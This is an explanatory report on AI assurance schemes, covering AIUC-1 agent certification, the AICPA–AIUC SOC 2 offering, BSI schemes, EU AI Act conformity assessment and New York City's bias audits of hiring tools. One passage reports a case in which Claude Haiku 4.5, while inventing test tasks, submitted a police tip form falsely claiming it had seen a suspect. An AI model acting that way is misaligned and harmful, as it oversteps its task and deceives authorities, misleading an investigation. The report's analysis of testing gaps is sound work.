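A company like this must first settle the scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", according to Zeltser, so the vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools, data flows and uses to include. A narrow scope could leave out the feature a customer relies on most.

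Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional approval from AIUC, says that companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 have a head start on AIUC-1 because the two standards overlap, particularly in governance and data security. Fieldguide says in its announcement that testing involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, with further tests of the agents' behaviour at least quarterly.

Fieldguide's co-founder, Chris Szymansky, said AIUC-1 certified the "traceability, human oversight, and guardrails" the company had built its agents around. That is only partly right, because the standard's "shoulds" include activity logs and many guardrails, but much of its human oversight is optional. A customer would need to know which optional controls Fieldguide had chosen.

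Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* sensibly advises firms to check that a certificate's scope matches the work they plan to do. A firm that wants an agent to examine clients' invoices should confirm that the testers covered that task and the agent's access to client files. It may have to ask for the details. The AIUC-1 certificate and reports for the coding tool Cursor, for example, are available on request, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026).

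Several other certificate holders work in accounting. KPMG says it is the first Big Four accounting firm with an AIUC-1 certified AI capability. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in November that BlackLine had, by its own account, become the first certified "agentic financial operations platform".

### Retesting every quarter

AIUC-1 combines quarterly tests with annual recertification, and AIUC updates the standard every quarter. Surveillance under ISO/IEC 42001 is only yearly, and Fieldguide notes that a year-old pass "says very little" about the system in use today.

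A company could replace an agent's underlying model the day after a quarterly test, and AIUC might not test the new version for almost three months. AIUC-1 requires a named person to approve such a change and the company to test the agent internally before release, but it does not require an earlier outside test.

AIUC recommends a stricter rule for banks, under which a change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions would trigger a new assessment of whatever the change affects. Adding this rule to AIUC-1 would close much of the gap between tests. Until then, buyers can follow Zeltser's advice and ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

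More frequent tests would not help with failures that nobody thought to test for. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

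The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting a form. A tester who checked each prohibition could have passed the agent and missed the false tip. AIUC-1's tests for decisions beyond an agent's intended scope are broader than such a checklist, but they would catch this behaviour only if a tester gave the agent a similar form. Scenarios taken from past incidents are good for preventing known failures from recurring but less useful for identifying new ones.

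### AIUC as certifier and insurer

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, whose income from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

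AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would bear losses on the agents they certify. Neely goes further, arguing that "the premium becomes the audit" because an insurer that prices leaks and false answers will discipline companies faster than a framework document will.

The founders have a point, because most certifiers risk their reputation when a certified product fails but don't pay for the damage. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each loss it keeps rather than passes to other insurers. The incentive is also weaker for certified companies that don't buy the insurance, and for harms that rarely lead to a claim. For example, a customer who follows an agent's bad advice may never find out that it was bad.

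Bearing the losses does not guarantee good judgement either. Before 2008, specialist insurers such as Ambac and MBIA guaranteed mortgage-backed securities and stood to lose heavily if the securities failed, yet badly underestimated the risk. Insurers have an even shorter claims record for AI agents.

AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and said it had kept its recommendations vendor-neutral for that reason. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because AIUC runs the recurring tests and a gap in its test scenarios could affect every certified agent at once.

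### SOC 2 and the accountants' joint offering

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed SOC 2 for companies that provide services to other companies. Licensed independent accountants use the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria to assess controls over an organisation's information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every examination covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

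The accountant might select 25 employees who left during the year and check how quickly the company closed their accounts. The accountant then issues a report with an opinion, not a certificate. A Type 2 report also describes the tests and their results, so a customer can see if the company was slow to close three of the 25 accounts.

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. The two halves cover different things:

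| | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A company's controls over the systems behind its service | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Example of a question | Can former employees still change the refund limit? | Can a customer talk the agent into exceeding the limit? |
| Main evidence | Records, interviews and samples | Evidence of controls, plus recurring attacks on the agent |
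| Result | An accountant's report | A certificate from AIUC |

The combination is useful because each half can find problems that the other would miss. A review of staff accounts could reveal that a former employee still had an administrator's password, for example, and attacking the agent through its chat window could reveal a prompt injection.

The two organisations call the offering the first "comprehensive, independent review" of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). "Comprehensive" is too strong, because a bank that buys a certified agent may connect it to different data and give it wider permissions than it had during the tests. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a bank has configured and controlled a particular use properly.

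The criteria accountants use to audit a company's controls may soon change. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, reported that the AICPA would take comments on new draft criteria until 15 January 2027. KPMG expects the revision to cover emerging technologies such as AI. These audits could then overlap more with tests that attack the company's AI agent, but would not replace them.

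### BSI's three schemes

BSI audits companies for AIUC-1 and also has its own schemes. Singal (2026) reported in October that BSI had launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management (*BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

The biometric scheme has the clearest criteria, because BSI assesses systems against the EU AI Act. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body, the Raad voor Accreditatie, had temporarily accredited it for this work. The systems it can assess include those that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or group them by physical or behavioural traits.

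In *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, BSI says it evaluates technical documentation, the maker's quality management system and supporting evidence. An assessor could therefore accept the error rates the maker reports after reviewing how the maker measured them. BSI says its separate AI Performance Service tests algorithms and datasets to check that systems behave as intended in real-world conditions. A buyer should ask whether a product has been through both.

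Biometric identification is easier to measure than the behaviour of an agent. A tester can compare 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people and count how often the system wrongly reports a match. If it does so ten times, its false match rate is 0.1 per cent. The tester can then use pairs showing the same person to measure how often the system misses a true match. A stricter setting reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so a useful result gives both rates at the same setting. It also gives them separately for groups such as women and men.

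Language models have no such standard pair of numbers for performance. The same model may summarise contracts well and answer questions about Danish tax badly, so a pass means little unless BSI states the tasks, the model version, the standard and the score it required. Product risk management appears closer to ISO/IEC 42001, since it concerns how a maker finds and reduces risks, but it has the advantage of focusing on a product. BSI does not yet appear to have published results for any product assessed under the three schemes.

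## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment required by law

AIUC-1 and the other schemes described so far are voluntary. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk AI system on the EU market or into service. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets or uses it under its own name. The Act applies whether the provider is in the EU or elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, 2026). For most high-risk uses, however, the provider does the assessment itself, and no outside body has to check the system.

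A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, among them hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if those laws require a third-party assessment of the product.

All high-risk systems must in principle meet the same requirements, set out in Articles 9 to 15. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of them sets a maximum error rate. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which leaves much of the judgment to whoever does the assessment.

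A provider may also conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the company that sells the loan-scoring program could not use it.

### Which systems need an outside body

Article 43 sets out the routes for conformity assessment. The main ones are internal control by the provider (Annex VI) and assessment by a notified body (Annex VII).

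| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including hiring and credit scoring | Internal control |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Other biometrics | Notified body |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to cover the AI requirements |

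For a program that ranks job applicants, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control. The provider can also hire an outside firm to examine the program, but internal control would remain the legally required procedure. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act without changing this rule. According to one of its recitals, the work of notified bodies among the uses in Annex III "currently concerns only biometric AI systems".

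The listed biometric systems are those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. Software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone, is not listed. A notified body would not assess a tool that infers job applicants' emotions from video either, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. If a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority does it instead of a notified body.

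Whether a regulated product needs third-party assessment depends on the product's own law. Medical-device law already requires a notified body for software that looks for tumours in scans, so that body also checks the AI requirements. Other laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The EU's omnibus preserved this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. It also moved machinery out of this group of products, and the Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation.

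### Internal control

Under Annex VI, the provider makes three checks. The loan program's provider would first verify that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It would then examine the program's technical documentation to judge whether the program meets the requirements. Finally, it would confirm that its design process and its monitoring of the program after sale match the documentation.

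In ISO's terms this is a first-party assessment, and it produces no certificate. It may still be thorough, for example if the company gives the work to people who did not build the program and lets them block its release. But the Act doesn't require that separation, so an engineer who chose the test data could also decide that the test was good enough. The company must keep the documentation for ten years and give it to the authorities on request, but the authorities don't approve it in advance.

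### Inside a notified-body assessment

The outside route, in Annex VII, is much more demanding:

1. The provider submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.
2. The body judges whether the quality management system meets Article 17, which covers design, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents, among other things.
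3. The body examines the technical documentation, including the system's purpose, design, training data and test results.
4. Where relevant, the provider must give the body full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the body needs it for the assessment.
5. The body can demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
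6. If all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, the body can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters.
7. The body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" or refuses it with detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

Suppose a company wants to sell face recognition for railway stations and reports a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, measured on well-lit passport photographs. A notified body could ask for the test images, notice that they look nothing like pictures from a station camera, and demand a new test. If the second test was no better, the notified body could run one itself. ISO/IEC 42001 places no comparable duty on auditors to test systems.

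Much still depends on the notified body's judgement. A body that is satisfied with the company's report does not have to run any tests, and two bodies could reasonably disagree about when they have exhausted other means and need access to the model itself.

A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a regulated product, and the body that issued it can renew it after a reassessment. In the meantime, the body periodically audits the provider's quality management system. The Act doesn't specify how often, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certificates require an audit every year. The body may visit the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may retest certified systems. If a system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

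Notified bodies that assess regulated products already had this procedure's powers over data, tests and models. The omnibus has now added the review of the quality management system and the later audits.

It also made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for some outside assessments, including those of biometric systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts a notified body with doing the assessment on its behalf. The provider still pays that body directly.

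### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

The loan company does not need a new assessment each time it retrains the program on new repayment records if its documentation describes the monthly retraining and how performance may change. It probably will need one if it replaces the program with a large language model or starts selling it to landlords for choosing tenants. This rule suits AI better than a certificate for a fixed version does, because an assessor can examine the planned changes along with the system. However, a vaguely worded plan could allow almost any change.

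A provider with a notified-body certificate must report to that body any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change needs a new assessment, though an authority can later disagree.

### The declaration of conformity and the CE mark

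After either route, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, states that it meets the Act's requirements, and lists any harmonised standards the provider applied and any notified body involved. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for compliance.

The provider then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. Software can have a digital mark if users can easily find it in the interface or through a machine-readable code. When a notified body has taken part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

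Buyers should look for that number. A hiring tool assessed under the Act will have a CE mark without a number, which means that the provider itself vouches for the tool. The CE mark is not a quality seal, and it does not mean that an EU official has examined the product.

### What harmonised standards add

Requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy are hard to apply without more detail, which the EU relies on harmonised standards to supply. The European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A system that conforms to the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must presume it meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard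 covers, according to the Commission's standardisation request. An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence that the system falls short.

Only one such standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appears to have completed the process by late 2026. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced it as the first standard supporting the Act. Earlier drafts were called prEN 18286. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and entered into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the reference to it.

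EN 18286 specifies how a provider should set up and maintain its quality management system. It doesn't limit how often a loan program may wrongly refuse people or specify how a provider should test for bias, so CEN-CENELEC's claim that "this standard changes everything" is too strong. CEN-CENELEC's standard on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft out for comment in May 2026.

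It is also unclear whether following a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Article 40 attaches the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. In the omnibus, the European Union wrote as if the presumption could cover Article 17 too, but it did not amend the sentence in Article 40 that creates it. A company that follows EN 18286 will still have good evidence that it meets Article 17.

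The missing standards matter most for biometrics, because a provider has to use a notified body until standards or common specifications exist. Once they do, a face-recognition company that applies them in full can assess itself, so outside scrutiny of biometrics could decrease.

The standards will fill in much of what the law leaves open, so it matters who writes them and whether others can follow the work. The European Ombudsman questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process was. In November 2026, she called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

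### What a voluntary certificate is worth under the Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN has adopted ISO's text, but a European standard gives this presumption only if the Commission requested it for that purpose and has published its reference. CertifAIEd gives no presumption either, because IEEE's published criteria are not a standard. Nor do the D-Seal and AIUC-1.

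These certificates can still save work. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will already have risk assessments, records of complaints and named managers, and can use them to show compliance with parts of Article 17. It must then check what else the Act requires, since a control that protects the company's reputation might not protect a rejected loan applicant.

Some cybersecurity certificates do have legal effect. Under Article 42, a system certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. In the omnibus, the European Union added a similar rule for systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of digital products. Neither rule covers fairness, accuracy or human oversight.

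For a standard like EN 18286, any presumption of conformity comes from conforming to the standard, and the provider needs no certificate to claim it. A certification body that audits against EN 18286 would be selling evidence that the provider conforms to the standard, which may be useful in a dispute with an authority.

### The dates after the omnibus

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In the omnibus, the European Union postponed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities:

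| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including hiring, credit and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review warns companies against treating the omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation. For high-risk systems, the EU postponed the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers, but not the articles on conformity assessment and certificates, which have applied since August 2026. A provider can therefore prepare its assessment now, although it has no duty to complete one before the postponed rules apply.

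Systems already on the market get a more generous exemption. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to the tool only if its design later changes significantly. Otherwise, the company can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so many will lose the exemption within a year or two. But the exemption gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then delay redesigning them, even where a redesign would make them safer.

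### How many notified bodies there are

A certifier becomes a notified body after a national authority checks its competence and independence and notifies the Commission and the other member states. Accreditation can support an application but does not replace this process, so the temporary accreditation that BSI announced in March 2026 did not by itself make BSI a notified body under the Act.

The number of bodies notified under the AI Act is probably small. In July 2026 the European Union cited delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as a reason for changing the law, and the codes that authorities must use when they notify a body took effect only on 27 July. The omnibus gives no figure, but the authoritative count is in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies.

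A designation covers only the kinds of AI specified by these codes. One code, for example, stands for emotion recognition, and another for AI that processes images and video. A body designated for medical devices cannot use that designation to assess face recognition in a railway station.

To avoid a gap, the European Union temporarily lets bodies already designated under product laws assess the AI in products covered by those laws, if their national authority has checked certain points about their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the requirements for products apply. A body that applies just before the deadline may therefore lack a designation when its clients need it to have one.

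### The dispute over self-assessment

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that certifiers had long experience with product safety but little with the risks that stand-alone AI poses to people's rights. Expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. The Commission therefore preferred internal checks backed by strong enforcement after sale, at least at first. The final Act gives much the same reason for limiting outside assessment.

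The EU's data protection authorities disagreed. In a joint opinion in June 2021, they recommended that a third party should generally assess high-risk AI before it reaches the market. When a company assesses its own program for ranking job applicants, for example, it decides which groups to test the program on and whether the results are good enough, even though it may have spent two years on the program and wants to sell it. An applicant whom the program ranks too low is unlikely to know, so complaints may never reveal the mistake.

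The Commission was right to worry about capacity for outside assessment. Five years after its proposal, much of the assessment system was still not in place, and a shortage of notified bodies had already delayed the certification of medical devices. Requiring outside assessment of every hiring and credit program in 2027 might have caused long queues or hurried reviews. Outside assessment can also fail badly, as it did with the French breast implants made from industrial silicone.

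But the delay also weakens the Commission's argument for self-assessment, which relied on authorities checking products after sale. The European Union gave the late establishment of those authorities as one of its reasons for the omnibus. Providers that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies, but these fines deter little if authorities are unlikely to find violations.

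Article 43(6) of the Act allows the Commission to extend the notified-body route to hiring and the other Annex III uses, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well internal control prevents harm, the Commission would need authorities to do more than read declarations. They could pick 50 hiring tools that had passed internal control, test them on the same sets of applications, and publish how many fell short of what their providers had declared.

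## New York City's bias audits: published results for hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the figures. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will allow the provider of a hiring tool to assess it without an outside auditor. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

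The city council passed the law in November 2021 and meant it to take effect in January 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, held two rounds of public comment before settling the detailed rules. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output" (a score, classification or recommendation) about a job applicant or an employee seeking promotion. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a computer must have at least partly determined which inputs the software uses and how much weight each gets. The law therefore doesn't cover a program whose weights people set entirely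 by hand, even if those weights are discriminatory.

The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rule, this is the case only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

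The law covers a program that ranks job applicants if an employer gives the ranking a weight of 40 per cent and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each. It does not cover the same program if the interview counts for 40 per cent and the ranking for 30, provided the ranking never overrules the other criteria. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, notes that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role.

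The employer makes this judgement itself and does not have to report it. The vendor has no duties under the law. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, attribute this mainly to the city's limited jurisdiction, since few developers of hiring tools are likely to be based there.

### The employer's duties

An employer may not use a covered tool whose last bias audit is more than a year old. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or have a financial interest in either.

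The employer must publish a summary of the results in the careers section of its website before using the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race was unknown, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must add the date it started using the tool, and keep all this online for at least six months after its last use.

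Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. A statement in the job advertisement or on the careers page is enough. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. The rule does not require employers to offer an alternative, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates it by describing a right to "opt out". Other laws may entitle a disabled applicant to an accommodation.

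The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without the required audit or publication counts as a separate violation, and so does each failure to give notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They found it unclear whether the city would count violations by system, applicant or job posting.

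### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 120 | 15% | 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 |

In this example, the tool selected women at 0.75 times the rate for men. Under a convention in American employment practice called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. If the tool had selected eight more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

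The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, so a ratio below 0.8 does not prove unlawful discrimination, nor does a higher one rule it out. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

### Scores and combined groups

Some tools score candidates without selecting any. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

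The auditor must make separate comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The department's rule includes an example in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". These are some of its figures:

| Comparison | Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Sex | Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Combined | Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
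| Combined | Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The ratio for women as a whole is just above four-fifths, but the ratio for Asian women is far below it, which an audit comparing only men and women would have missed. However, the group of Asian women is so small that its rate depends on three people. If one more Asian woman had scored above the median, the ratio would have risen to 0.44. For this reason, the auditor may omit the ratio for a group that is under 2 per cent of the data, but must still publish the group's size and rate and justify the omission.

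The median is also a poor guide to who gets interviewed if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio would be 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the interview rate is 4% for women and 16% for men, a ratio of 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores, because employers set their own cut-offs.

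### Validity, disability and age

A program that picked candidates at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample, but it would be useless for finding good employees. To learn whether a tool is valid, an auditor would have to compare its scores with a measure such as later job performance, which the law doesn't require. Without evidence of validity, a low ratio is also ambiguous, because the tool may be measuring a skill the job requires or something irrelevant that differs between groups.

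The required categories also leave out disability and age. A tool that scores recorded interviews might mark down people who stammer while its published ratios for sex and race all stay above 0.9. The notice might help an applicant who stammers to ask for another kind of interview, but only if they find it and realise that the tool assesses speech.

### Pooled, artificial and missing data

An audit normally uses historical data from the tool's use. In the department's example of a tool that screens CVs, the vendor collects this data from several employers and gives it to the auditor. An employer that has already used the tool may rely on an audit of this pooled data if it contributes its own.

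Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a tool has selected 1,000 of 5,000 men and 1,000 of 5,000 women at other companies. Another employer then adds its data, in which the tool selected 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.50 at that employer but 0.99 for the pool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) makes a similar objection about jobs, because the department's example appears to merge data from different positions as well as different employers.

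Employers may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The rule doesn't specify how to produce test data, but it requires an explanation in the summary. Gerchick and colleagues found two audits whose test data could show little about how the tools treat real people. One used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores, and the other used data that gave every group the same selection rate.

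Their study covered every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Each audit examined one tool for one type of position. Seventy-five per cent of the reports used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. The researchers could not identify the data source in the rest. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain the same underlying results for tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling data across employers could explain this, but readers could not tell how much of the data came from each company.

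Missing applicant data was a more widespread problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and in several they far outnumbered the rest. In the earlier example, suppose another 200 people had applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 120 out of 1,000, and their ratio to men would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.60.

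Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because it assigns all the missing people to a single group. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of sex and race as the other applicants, 28 per cent could be below 0.8. Even with the lower figure, a reader often cannot tell whether a tool's ratios are above or below 0.8.

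### The search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues studied how many employers had published audits or notices. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers selected most of the employers from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates, and they checked the students' findings after the search.

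| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers emailed to applicants. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and the law was only a few months old. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

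The study does not establish that most employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use an automated tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish an audit it has. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

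Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. This may protect applicants from a biased program, but the law does not require a bias audit of the human reviewers who replace it.

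### Unfavourable results and the auditors' accounts

The employers in the Cornell study had posted 13 distinct audit reports with 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of their audits. The results differ partly because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. A single audit may contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53 per cent. The later collection was also larger and covered another year. All of its low ratios involved race or combined groups, rather than men compared with women as a whole. Some of these groups may have been small enough for chance to explain the result.

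Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios before their study began. The employer did not answer their questions and may simply have stopped using the tool.

Groves and colleagues provide better evidence from interviews with 17 experts and practitioners working under the law, conducted between July 2023 and January 2024. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Interviewees also said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below the four-fifths threshold. These are recollections, and some auditors with published audits declined to take part. But they are consistent with clients' incentive to withhold unfavourable results, and they suggest that the published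 audits give too favourable a picture of the tools in use.

The law sets no pass mark, but in most of the interviews auditors described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they still had to address because clients cared about it. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime because it relied on transparency and defined covered tools narrowly. They attributed the narrow definition to industry lobbying.

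Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and the rule does little to help them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rule doesn't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor can calculate every required ratio from a vendor's spreadsheet without running the tool. If the spreadsheet omits some rejected applicants, the ratios may be wrong even though the auditor calculated them correctly.

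### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff tested how well that worked by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer suspected of the violation. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports a total of two real complaints in the two years. A working hotline might not have raised that number much, since applicants who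 receive no notice are unlikely to know that a program was involved.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it could not have identified employers that used a covered tool and published nothing.

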